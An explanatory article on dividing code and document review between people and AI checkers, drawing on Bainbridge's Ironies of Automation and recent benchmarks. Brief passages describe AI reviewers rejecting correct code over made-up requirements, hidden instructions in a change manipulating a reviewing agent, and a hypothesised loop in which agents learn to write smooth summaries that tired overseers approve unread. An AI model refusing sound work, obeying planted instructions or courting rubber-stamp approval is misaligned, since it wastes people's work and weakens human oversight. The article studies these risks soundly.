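# Dividing review work between people and AI so that reviewers can still catch serious errors

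## Bainbridge's argument and why it applies to checking AI drafts

In review, someone other than the drafter judges whether work is acceptable before it takes effect. Software teams review changes to code; law firms, ministries and hospitals review contracts, rules and reports. People used to do both the drafting and the reviewing. AI systems now do much of the drafting, and in many organisations an AI checker also inspects each draft first and either reports problems or approves it. People then handle the errors and cases that remain, and get less of the routine practice that taught them to find errors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same pattern in process plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

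The running example is an invented software team whose product stores customer records. An AI agent has just rewritten the nightly job that deletes expired accounts, and the automatic tests pass. The AI checker flagged one unhandled exception, the agent fixed it, and the checker approved the change. A human reviewer now has about half an hour to decide whether to approve it too. The code is tidy and meets the task description. But the description omits the requirement that accounts under a legal hold must survive expiry. The old job skipped those accounts because of a condition in a file that the new version no longer uses. If the reviewer approves the change, the job will delete them tonight. To prevent that, the reviewer has to know, or think to ask, why the old condition existed, and the checker's findings give no reason to ask.

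Data loss of this kind is a serious error, meaning one of a type the organisation has named in advance as damaging. The invented team receives 1,000 changes a week, and 20 of them contain a serious error. Its ten reviewers each have 20 hours a week for review. Reading a change properly takes 30 minutes, so together they can read 400 changes a week.

### How review works, and how much AI now drafts

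Code review follows much the same steps in most companies. A developer or an AI agent proposes a set of edits, which many teams call a pull request, and the reviewer sees them compared line by line with the existing code. Software builds the program and runs the tests. The reviewer reads the edits, comments, asks for revisions and finally approves. The change then merges into the shared codebase and goes out to users, and the team can revert it if it causes problems. Besides finding bugs, review helps people understand the code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, describe it as the traditional way people come to understand code that others wrote, and they cite earlier research in which reviewers named understanding the change as their main difficulty.

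Document review is looser than code review. A drafter circulates a text, a reviewer checks it against its sources and the rules it has to satisfy, the drafter revises it, and someone with authority signs it. A document has no build that can fail and usually no tests to run, so a wrong figure or a missing legal power may go unnoticed until someone relies on it.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Google says that AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers then review it (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*). In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026. Bodkin and colleagues put OpenAI, like Google and Anthropic, at 75% or more.

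AI does much of the checking as well. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, reports that Claude both writes and reviews about 90% of the code on the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The blogger paddo (2026) summarises the process in *Claude Reviewing Claude*. Claude runs the build and the tests, and a subagent reads the change in a fresh context. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel while others vote on each finding, a separate pass checks for security flaws, and a classifier sorts changes by risk. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, writes that the team aims to minimise human review time without increasing reverts or incidents. Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, writes that Claude is the primary creator and reviewer of code across the company and that human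 engineers are responsible for final approval.

The practice is also common outside the AI companies. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey.

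A change approved at the end of such a chain can still contain serious bugs. In logs that paddo kept, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. Those logs cover one person's work and the changes may not be typical, so they show that the problem occurs but not how often. Anthropic has a firmer figure. It looked back at past incidents on its claude.ai service and found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them and missed the other two thirds.

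### What Bainbridge argued

Bainbridge, then at University College London, wrote about plants in which automatic controllers ran the process while an operator stood by. By "irony" she meant a result directly opposite to what one would expect. Her argument starts with designers who regard operators as unreliable and inefficient and so try to remove them. These designers can automate only what they know how to automate, so the operator keeps whatever remains. That may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and the designers may have given little thought to the support those tasks need. Designers also make errors, which she counted as a major source of trouble in operation. On the invented team, spotting the missing legal-hold rule fell to the reviewer because neither the tests nor the checker covered it, not because anyone had decided that the job suited a person.

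In Bainbridge's account, automation leaves the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which decays without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. A former expert who has spent a long time monitoring an automatic controller may perform like the novice. Operators also tend to have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the situation demands unusual actions, so they need more skill than average.

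Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades in a similar way. People easily recall what they use often, and Bainbridge held that this knowledge develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked. People retain little from classroom teaching without practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A software team is in the same position if its reviewers learned by writing and checking code themselves before the agents arrived. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites later aviation research that found manual skills largely intact under automation but diagnosis weaker. This part of her argument is therefore the more relevant one for reviewers.

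Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs to know what the process is doing at the moment. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. They used the readings to work out predictions and decisions they could draw on later. Anyone who has to act quickly without that preparation acts on minimal information. The reviewer of the deletion job lacks that preparation because they took no part in the choices that produced the change. The Claude Code team has come to accept not having a full picture. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) relays the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase.

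Bainbridge thought people could not monitor an automated system in the way designers usually intended. Vigilance experiments going back to Norman Mackworth's in 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The monitoring therefore has to be done by an alarm, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. The traditional way to make operators pay attention was to have them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers may have seen the same problem with approval checklists, which people can fill in without paying attention to the items.

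Bainbridge thought another difficulty was more serious. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. A computer applies fully specified rules faster than a person can, and to more variables, so the person cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. And if the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what grounds the operator should overrule it. AI checkers put reviewers in a similar position, because the checkers are often good. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's review agents catch bugs that human reviewers often miss, and that the share of changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced them. Deferring to such a checker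 is usually the right decision. The deletion job is one of the exceptions, but to the reviewer it looks the same as the other cases.

Bainbridge also remarked that, for morale, a job is among the worst kinds if it is very boring and carries great responsibility, but gives the worker no chance to acquire the qualities that responsibility demands. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

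### Her remedies, and the rule she rejected

Bainbridge's first suggestion for maintaining operators' skills was to let them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If that was impossible, she wanted them to practice on simulators. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training also has to teach general problem-solving strategies. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because operators rarely have to intervene.

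Bainbridge recommended alarms for rare events that someone must notice quickly and, if necessary, alarms on the alarms, though she warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses more than it helps. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a developing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. The equivalent in review is a checker that approves a change without reporting that it could not run half the tests. She wrote that when a person has to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed that the person can keep up with, even if this is less efficient. She rejected the popular idea of keeping operators attentive by making the computer fail more often on purpose, because they would then stop trusting it.

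These remedies all assume that a company should design the human part of the work on purpose. That put Bainbridge at odds with an older rule. Paul Fitts, a founder of human factors engineering, proposed in 1951 to list the functions a system has to perform and then ask which of them people should carry out and which machines should. Engineers call the result the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Bainbridge, following several other writers, judged it no longer sufficient because it doesn't cover how person and computer fit together or how the person stays competent. Taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder, because people get practice and context from the easy parts. A company could follow the list by giving the AI checker every class of bug that it finds better than people do, without considering whether the reviewers can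 still do the remaining work.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, identify an assumption that underlies the list but that Bainbridge did not address explicitly. They call it the substitution principle, the belief that a machine can replace a person in one function without changing anything else. This holds only if the parts do not interact, but in a review process they do, because the first check determines what the second reader sees. Hollnagel and Dekker also argue that engineers wrongly treat human variability as a defect, when systems run largely because people adapt to conditions that no designer imagined. A reviewer who wonders about a deleted condition without being told to is a small example. Their argument is conceptual, though, and they do not measure how often such improvisation rescues a system and how often it does damage.

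In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens offered a finer scheme than the Fitts list, splitting automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each function can be automated to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. They asked designers to judge a proposed level first by its effect on the person's workload, awareness, complacency and skill, and then by its reliability and the consequences of its errors. In code review, an AI system might collect the files relevant to a change, mark suspicious lines, recommend approval, or merge the change itself, and a team can accept the first two without the others. Later researchers described a drawback of high levels of automation. Barry Strauch's *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 reassessment that borrows Bainbridge's title, quotes Mica Endsley's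 "automation conundrum", which holds that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over.

### How far the comparison holds

Bainbridge's operators had to control a process while it was running, whereas a reviewer works on a text that stays still. The reviewer of the deletion job can read it twice, run it on sample data, find out who added the old condition and leave the change unmerged until that person answers. Bainbridge concluded that "humans working without time-pressure can be impressive problem solvers" and that they do worse when time is short. Her points about manual control therefore hardly apply to review, and the half-hour limit, which comes from people watching for rare signals, applies only loosely to active reading. The rest of her argument still applies, because leftover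 tasks, unused knowledge and missing context cause problems even for a reviewer with plenty of time.

One of the accidents Strauch describes supports this. In 2010 an oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, and alarms reached the control room in Edmonton almost at once. For more than 17 hours the operators attributed them to column separation, a break in the flow that rising and falling terrain can cause. They restarted the pumps twice, pushing more oil through the rupture, and the supervisors they called in agreed with their diagnosis. More than 800,000 gallons spilled. Nobody had to act within seconds, but the extra hours did not help because they had settled on the wrong explanation. Strauch, a former accident investigator who worked on this case, matches several other accidents to Bainbridge's predictions just as closely. But he chose them as illustrations, so they show that such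 failures happen but not how often.

Strauch's article also contains the best evidence against a pessimistic reading of Bainbridge. When she wrote, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States. As of 2017, the country's most recent fatal accident involving a commercial jet was in 2013, and cockpits had become far more automated in the meantime. Strauch credits better hardware and software, procedures, oversight and training, but still considers the ironies unresolved. Both can be true, because automation can make a whole system safer while making the human part of it harder. Something similar may be happening in software. According to paddo, the Claude Code team's merged changes more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. That is an improvement, although the revert rate includes only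 errors that somebody noticed.

Reviewers' great advantage over plant operators is time, but they lose it as the queue grows. On the invented team, reading all 1,000 changes properly would take 500 hours a week, but the reviewers have only 200, or 12 minutes per change. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found this bottleneck in data from 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, review times rose, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviews had more comments. In the survey that Kerner describes, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

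Reviewers in open-source AI projects seem to have responded by reading less closely. Bodkin and colleagues found that the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024, while human comments per thousand lines fell by roughly half or more. This does not contradict Chen and Stratton, who counted comments per review, not per line. The drop doesn't prove inattention, since cleaner code would also attract fewer comments, but it fits what Anthropic heard from its customers, that reviewers were skimming many changes rather than reading them closely.

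### Four measures

A team can measure whether a division of work leaves reviewers able to catch serious errors, and four quantities are enough for most purposes. The error rate of the queue, or prevalence, is the share of items reaching a reviewer that contain a serious error. The detection rate, also called recall or hit rate, is the share of items with a serious error in which the checker or reviewer finds it. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the checker or reviewer reports as faulty. Sensitivity, or d′ (read "d-prime"), combines the detection and false-alarm rates into one measure of how well a checker, human or AI, separates faulty items from sound ones.

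A detection rate means little by itself, because a checker that objects to everything scores 100%. Suppose that the invented team's AI checker produces these results in a week:

| | 20 changes with a serious error | 980 sound changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI checker reports a problem | 16 | 98 |
| AI checker approves | 4 | 882 |

Its detection rate is 16/20, or 80%, and its false-alarm rate is 98/980, or 10%. The formula for sensitivity is

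d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 80% gives 0.84 and 10% gives −1.28. So d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. A checker that flagged faulty and sound changes equally often would score 0.

Suppose someone raises the checker's threshold for flagging a change. It now flags 10 of the 20 faulty changes and 17 of the 980 sound ones. The detection rate has dropped to 50% and the false-alarm rate to 1.7%, but d′ is still about 2.1, so the checker separates faulty changes from sound ones as well as before. Human reviewers' thresholds can shift in the same way, and a team that tracks only the detection rate will mistake the shift for a loss of ability. However, d′ assumes that the signs of error in faulty and sound items follow two normal curves of equal width. It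 is also unstable with only 20 faulty items, since one more catch in the first example would raise it from 2.12 to 2.32.

The table also gives the error rate of the queue, which depends on which changes go to people. The rate is 2% across all 1,000 changes, 14% among the 114 that the checker flagged, and 0.45% among the 886 that it approved. A reviewer who spends all 20 hours on approved changes reads 40 of them a week and encounters a serious error once every five or six weeks.

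## Find out which errors the AI checker misses

Each week the invented team's AI checker approves four changes that contain a serious error. These errors are part of the residue, the errors and cases that automation leaves for people. To divide the work sensibly, the team has to learn what kinds of errors its checker misses, not just how many. If all four are dropped requirements, like the legal hold in the deletion job, the team needs reviewers who know the product's history. If they are crashes under heavy load, a load test will probably find more of them than a reviewer would. If they are spread evenly across every kind of bug, the team has little reason to give a person one approved change rather than another.

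### What code review agents miss

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on code. In a "lights-off" factory, AI writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision. The paper tests how close current agents come to this using CRBugBench, a set of past code changes that each contain a bug people later confirmed and fixed. Many earlier benchmarks scored AI reviewers on whether they matched human reviewers' comments, so an agent lost marks for finding a real bug that the human had overlooked.

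Human reviewers had pointed out about half of the bugs in comments, and developers had fixed those before merging. To find them, the researchers collected 1.4 million review threads from popular open-source projects, sampled 90 per project, and had a language model discard comments about style, naming and other matters that were not bugs. The other half had passed review and were reported and fixed later. To find the change that introduced each of these, the researchers ran git blame, which shows the commit that last touched each line, on the lines the fix had altered or deleted. This can identify the wrong change, because the last person to touch a line may only have tidied it. A language model therefore checked 1,168 pairs of a fix and the change traced from it, and 689 remained after further screening. The researchers examined 40 finished items by hand and judged that 37 were real bugs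 that a reviewer could have found with the material available.

The public part of CRBugBench has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects. Another 800 tasks come from two very large proprietary repositories at one company. In each task, the agent receives the repository as it stood before a change, the change itself and its description, without being told that there is a bug. It lists its findings by severity, and three language models decide by majority vote whether any finding describes the known bug.

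The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the public bugs within its first five comments. Its reviews cost about $3 and took about ten minutes on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the leading Claude model five months earlier, found 47.7%. Performance was up to 25.5% lower on the proprietary code, partly because only 23% of the proprietary bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% of the public ones. But this difference explained only a fifth of the gap, so a team with a large private codebase should not expect the public figure to hold.

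Yang and colleagues also ran a regression to estimate how each feature of a change or bug affects detection when the other features stay the same. An odds ratio above 1 means agents found bugs more often when the feature was present, and one below 1 means they found them less often. For instance, a ratio of 2.62 for bugs visible in the changed lines means that if agents find half of the bugs that aren't visible there, they find about 72% of otherwise similar bugs that are visible.

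| Feature of the change or bug | Odds ratio for finding the bug |
|---|---|
| The bug is visible in the changed lines | 2.62 |
| The bug is severe | 1.91 |
| The change mixes kinds of file, such as code, tests and configuration | 0.80 |
| The change is larger (by one standard deviation, on a log scale) | 0.59 |
| The change is itself a bug fix, not a new feature | 0.52 |
| The bug affects usability, not whether the function works | 0.45 |

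Programming language and repository size made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that on bug fixes, agents concentrate on whether the fix works and pay less attention to what else it breaks. These associations in past data do not prove causes, but they match earlier findings that human reviewers also do worse on large and mixed changes.

The agents usually found the right file but often failed to diagnose the bug. In runs by the six leading models, they opened the file that contained the bug 95.6% of the time and commented on it 80.2% of the time, but diagnosed the bug correctly only 56.2% of the time. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and ran code in only about 8% of their steps. Some accepted what the developer had written about the code. In one task from Selenium, a browser-testing tool, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and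 the change's description both stated the intended behaviour, which the code did not implement. An AI checker could make the same mistake with the invented team's deletion job, because the job's description leaves out the legal hold.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used a similar tracing method on 174 changes and reported much lower scores, with the best systems finding about a third of the known bugs. Those systems ran on older models, such as GPT-5.2, so the figure is out of date, but two other results are still useful. First, the two strongest models found 46% and 49% of high-severity bugs but only 26% to 27% of medium-severity ones, which supports CRBugBench's finding that severe bugs are easier for agents to find. Second, the commercial reviewer Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the known bugs, even though 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judges its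 checker by the quality of its comments could therefore badly overestimate how many bugs it finds.

### Whether the remaining errors suit people

People may also be bad at catching the errors that AI misses. Bainbridge observed that the operator's job consisted of what designers had failed to automate, which gives no reason to expect people to do it well. CRBugBench allows a rough test. Human reviewers did better than agents on maintainability problems (odds ratio 2.70) but worse on severe bugs (0.45) and reliability bugs (0.59), which make up many of the errors that organisations most want to catch.

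However, CRBugBench counts a bug as caught by people if it came from a review comment, and as missed if it came from a later fix. Users seldom report that code is hard to maintain, so maintainability problems would enter the benchmark mainly through review comments, while severe failures are more likely to be reported by users. The pattern could therefore arise partly from how the bugs were collected, even if reviewers were equally good at catching both kinds of problem. The comparison still counts against the assumption that people will catch the severe errors that agents miss, but it doesn't cleanly measure reviewers' ability.

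The same caution applies to the benchmark's most quotable result, that people alone catch 50% of the bugs, the best agent 71.9%, and the two together 82.1%. The researchers themselves say that the human figure follows from how they built the benchmark. They took about half of the bugs from review comments, so people had already caught about half. If they had taken 700 from comments and 300 from later fixes, the human figure would have been 70%. The combined figure depends on the same choice, because it adds the 50% that people caught to the 32.1% that only the agent caught (64.2% of the other half).

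The agent found 79.6% of the bugs in the half that human reviewers had caught, but only 64.2% in the half they had missed. So bugs that are hard for people to find tend to be hard for agents too. Of every 1,000 bugs in this mix, the agent missed about 280, of which human reviewers had caught about 100 and missed about 180. Another person reviewing in the usual way might not find many of those 180.

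People are well suited to catching some of the errors that AI misses, especially where the judgement depends on knowing a project. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied reviews of instruction files, the prose documents that tell coding agents how to behave in a repository. Missing content was the subject of 24.6% of human comments, compared with 5.4% of AI comments. AI reviewers commented far more on formatting and structure (19.0% against 2.8%). People also raised nearly all the objections that a rule was out of date or should not exist. The researchers then gave three AI reviewers the full repositories and checked how many of 1,912 human concerns they raised. Individually, the AI reviewers raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns. Together, they raised 6.9%.

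Those percentages understate the difference in ability, because the answer key was made from human comments. An AI reviewer got no credit for finding a valid problem that no person had mentioned, and nobody measured how many problems the people missed. But the human concerns were mostly sound, and authors later acted on 71% of the recorded concerns that all three AI reviewers had missed. The difference in subject matter is similar in ordinary code review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, a 2026 analysis of 278,790 review conversations, found that more than 95% of AI comments concerned defects or code improvements, whereas people also discussed testing, asked questions to understand the code and shared knowledge.

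### What AI reviewers overlook in documents

Documents seldom have a later fix that identifies the faulty line, so researchers often plant errors in sound documents. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and two commercial review tools. The models found almost all of the first set of errors, so Litvak made subtler ones, partly by deleting text. The best system then found 71 of the 100 and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93. Running the same model three times added nothing, so the improvement came from combining different systems.

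The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. From one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that it reported every measure and the disclosures about pre-registration, in which researchers commit to their plan before they see the data. Without them, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. A careful reviewer would have asked about this. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and nobody knows how often such errors occur in real papers, so the score of 71 does not predict performance on an ordinary manuscript. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, got a similar result in eight other fields, where the best system found 71.6% of planted errors and six models together found 83.3%.

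Adding more AI checkers is no replacement for adding a person. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones no human reviewer had raised. But pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their points and pairs of people in only 3%, so a second AI reviewer would add fewer new points than a second person would.

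*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), from the AI-evaluation company Composo, examined omissions more closely, using the kind of notes that AI "scribes" draft from medical consultations. A second model often checks such notes against the transcript. The researchers made 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound note and a copy containing one known error, and tried eight ways of asking a model to judge them. When the error was an addition or alteration, the judges scored the faulty note below the sound one in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was a missing fact, the figure was 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%.

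Rewording the prompt, optimising it with software and taking several votes did not produce a usable detector. According to the researchers, an added error gives the model a passage to check, but the question "is anything missing?" does not. They got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether the note contained each one. In the table, d′ is calculated from the published rates with the formula given earlier.

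| Method | Detection rate for omissions | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight original designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.1 |
| List the facts, then check each in a separate step | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| List and check in one prompt, with more room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.2 |

The two listing methods separate faulty notes from sound ones about equally well, and differ mainly in how readily they flag a note. Both still miss most omissions. They also fail when a note leaves a fact out of its proper place but mentions it elsewhere.

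Models also miss omissions outside medicine. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original text and a shortened copy and asked what was missing, and the models did poorly. It did not test code review, where newer models and the ability to run code may help. The legal-hold error is still an omission, though, so the same remedy should apply in principle. A checker that first listed everything the old deletion job did, and then looked for each item in the new one, would at least have the legal hold on its list. People do not seem to find omissions especially hard to catch. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages missed omissions about as often as other errors.

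### Sound work that the checker rejects

The map also has to include false alarms, because someone has to deal with each one. Jin and Chen reported in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (early 2026) that models often rejected correct code. They asked five models to judge correct and faulty solutions to short programming exercises without running any code. On one set of exercises, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct solutions when it had to answer only yes or no, and 73% when it also had to explain its answer and propose a fix. In nearly half of the mistaken rejections, the model claimed a flaw in the program's logic, often without an example that would show it. In another 14%, it relied on a requirement it had made up.

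Asking for explanations and fixes seems to have changed the models' threshold for reporting an error more than their ability to tell errors from correct work. On another set, the longer prompt raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's detection rate from 95% to 97.5% and its false-alarm rate from 40% to 50%, so d′ barely changed, from 1.9 to 2.0.

Newer models reject correct code much less often. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written changes to Django, a web framework. All the changes had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected only 2 of the 35 correct changes, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 rejected between 2 and 7, depending on how much effort the researchers told it to spend. The models could read the repository and run tests, and their instructions told them to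 reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. These better conditions may explain part of the improvement over Jin and Chen's results.

Opus 5.5 raised the same two false alarms at low and high effort, but it accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort. Its d′ rose from about 1.1 to 1.7, so extra effort, unlike the longer prompts, made it better at telling wrong changes from correct ones. These miss rates may be overstated, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked.

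At the checker's current false-alarm rate of 10%, the invented team's reviewers spend 49 of their 200 weekly hours reading 98 sound changes. A rate of 2 in 35 would reduce that to 28 hours. At the 73% that GPT-4o reached, false alarms would take about 360 hours a week, far more than the reviewers have.

### How to map the residue

A team should decide what counts as an error before it starts counting. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had a model confirm or reject possible errors in medical notes, first under a strict instruction and then under a lenient one. The same model, given the same evidence, confirmed 9.3% of them under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. If a team's standard changes between two tests of its checker, the team could mistake that for a change in the checker. The organisation's list of serious errors should settle most cases,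 and a written rule can cover the rest.

Then collect past errors from incident reports, reverted changes, bug fixes and review comments, and trace each to the change that introduced it, as the CRBugBench researchers did. Anthropic's look back at its past incidents was a test of this kind. Take errors that reviewers caught as well as errors that escaped, and record which is which. If possible, take them from before the checker came into use. Errors that escaped afterwards had already got past the checker, so a collection made up only of those would make it look worse than it is. For documents, use corrections, complaints and successful legal challenges, and go back to the version that someone signed. If there are too few, plant errors in sound documents and include deletions, because altered sentences alone would hide the weakness that Litvak found. (Planting errors to test people is a separate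 exercise.)

The checker should run on each item exactly as it does in daily work, with the same model, prompt, effort setting and file access. It should not see the fix, anything else that postdates the change, or any hint that there is an error. It should also run on a sample of sound changes, to measure the false-alarm rate. A person should decide whether each finding describes the known error, because a comment on the right file may be about something else. The organisation's own code is best for this test, since a model may remember public code from its training. Shen and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 could write out 67% of the new lines in Django's official fixes from the problem descriptions alone. Reviews that drew on such memories accepted wrong changes more often than other reviews did.

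Now tabulate the misses by class. Suppose that the invented team finds 60 serious errors from the year before it introduced its checker:

| Class of error | Past errors | Checker finds | Checker misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty logic in the changed lines | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| Damage to code outside the change | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| Failure under load or at certain times | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Dropped or unstated requirement | 10 | 4 | 6 |
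| All | 60 | 48 | 12 |

The checker caught 80% of the errors overall, but half of those it missed were dropped or unstated requirements, which made up only a sixth of all errors. If this year's errors resemble last year's, about two of the four serious errors that the checker approves each week are of this kind. But the checker found 4 of only 10 such errors, so its true detection rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%. Reviewers can use the table to decide where to look first, but it doesn't prove that the checker can handle any class of error by itself. The table also includes only errors that somebody eventually noticed.

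If the team wants to use the results to improve the checker's instructions, it should set aside some of the past errors for the final test only. When Fox and colleagues let software optimise their prompts, one new prompt did better than the original on the 20 consultations used to select it but slightly worse on 47 others.

Teams should repeat the test whenever the model changes, even if the new one has a better overall score. In CRBugBench, some switches to a model that was better overall still brought regressions of up to 8.9%. Claude Opus 5 was more consistent, with regressions of at most 1.2%, but its lead over other models was much smaller on refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does, than on new features and bug fixes. Asking for more comprehensive reviews noticeably helped most of the older models but made little difference to Opus 5. A change of model can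 therefore change which errors the checker misses, and if the test isn't repeated, reviewers may keep looking for errors that the checker now finds.

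## Decide which work a person must read

The invented team knows which errors its AI checker misses, and so where to look, but it must still decide how many changes its reviewers should open. They have 200 hours a week, enough to read 400 of the 1,000 changes properly. The team can choose from four rules: have people read every change, none of them, those in which a mistake would do the most harm, or those the AI is least sure about. The last two are forms of routing, which means sending some items to people and letting others through without a human reader. A change let through this way is "cleared".

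If the team insists on reading everything, each change gets 12 minutes instead of 30. Suppose the team instead clears 600 low-risk-looking changes that the checker approved, without reading them, and two contain a serious error. The other 400 contain 18 serious errors and take 200 hours to review at 30 minutes each. Hurrying through all 1,000 would catch more serious errors only if reviewers with 12 minutes found more than 90% of what they would find with 30. That seems unlikely for an error like the missing legal hold, which a reviewer discovers by asking why an old condition existed. If the team chose the 400 changes at random, they would contain only eight serious errors on average. Routing therefore helps a great deal if the team can tell in advance which changes are safe.

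### The case for dropping mandatory review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues that people should read almost none of the code they now review. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and code authors often wait more than a day for useful comments. The comments are mostly about style and small improvements, and earlier research at Microsoft found that reviews caught few deep logical bugs. Monperrus argues that agents can look for defects, enforce conventions and explain the code to newcomers, on every change and at any hour.

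Monperrus considers it a dead end to have AI write the code and keep people as mandatory reviewers. An agent produces hundreds of plausible lines, the tests pass, and real scrutiny takes more effort than a reviewer can spare, so approval becomes a formality. The review queue still grows, so the organisation loses the speed of AI coding without getting a real review. Monperrus would instead have independent agents review each change and show a person only a summary of what the agents agreed on. The person would step in if the agents reported doubt or the change crossed a risk threshold.

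People would still need to approve high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be accountable. Monperrus also makes an exception for changes "whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given access to". The legal hold is such a requirement. The exception is right in principle, but the team has no way to apply it, because nobody would know to send the deletion job to a person without already knowing about the hold, and the agents would have no reason to report doubt.

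Monperrus presents no new data and concedes that the field lacked a controlled comparison of agents and human reviewers. CRBugBench provides part of that comparison. Human reviewers had caught some of the bugs that the best agent missed, which suggests that people still add something. Monperrus responds to the objection that an agent may silently approve a bad change by proposing that several agents based on different models should have to agree. This helps only if the models make different mistakes, and those tested on CRBugBench's Selenium task did not. Monperrus also grants that an attacker could hide instructions in a change to manipulate the reviewing agent, and that no known defence fully prevents this.

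Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that people often approve agents' work without examining it, but they blame the way companies build and deploy agents. An agent that keeps asking for permission wears its users out until they approve without reading. Its plans and logs are too long, and arrive too fast, for anyone to follow. Users also lose skill and knowledge, as Bainbridge's operators did. The researchers write that "oversight degrades the overseer" and describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve fluent, confident summaries, the agent will learn to write more of them.

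The two papers differ most over such summaries. Monperrus thinks a person who approves the agents' joint verdict is using judgement where it matters. Mitchell and colleagues think a smooth summary can stop people from using judgement at all, and they cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do. Their paper is a position paper, and the evidence for the steps in its argument is uneven. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and much of the research on lost skills concerns tasks other than review.

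But they do not want people to read everything either, so the two papers are closer on how much to read than their titles suggest. They would specify in advance what an agent may do without approval, let software check whatever needs no judgement, and group related actions so that a person can assess them together. They would also bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it.

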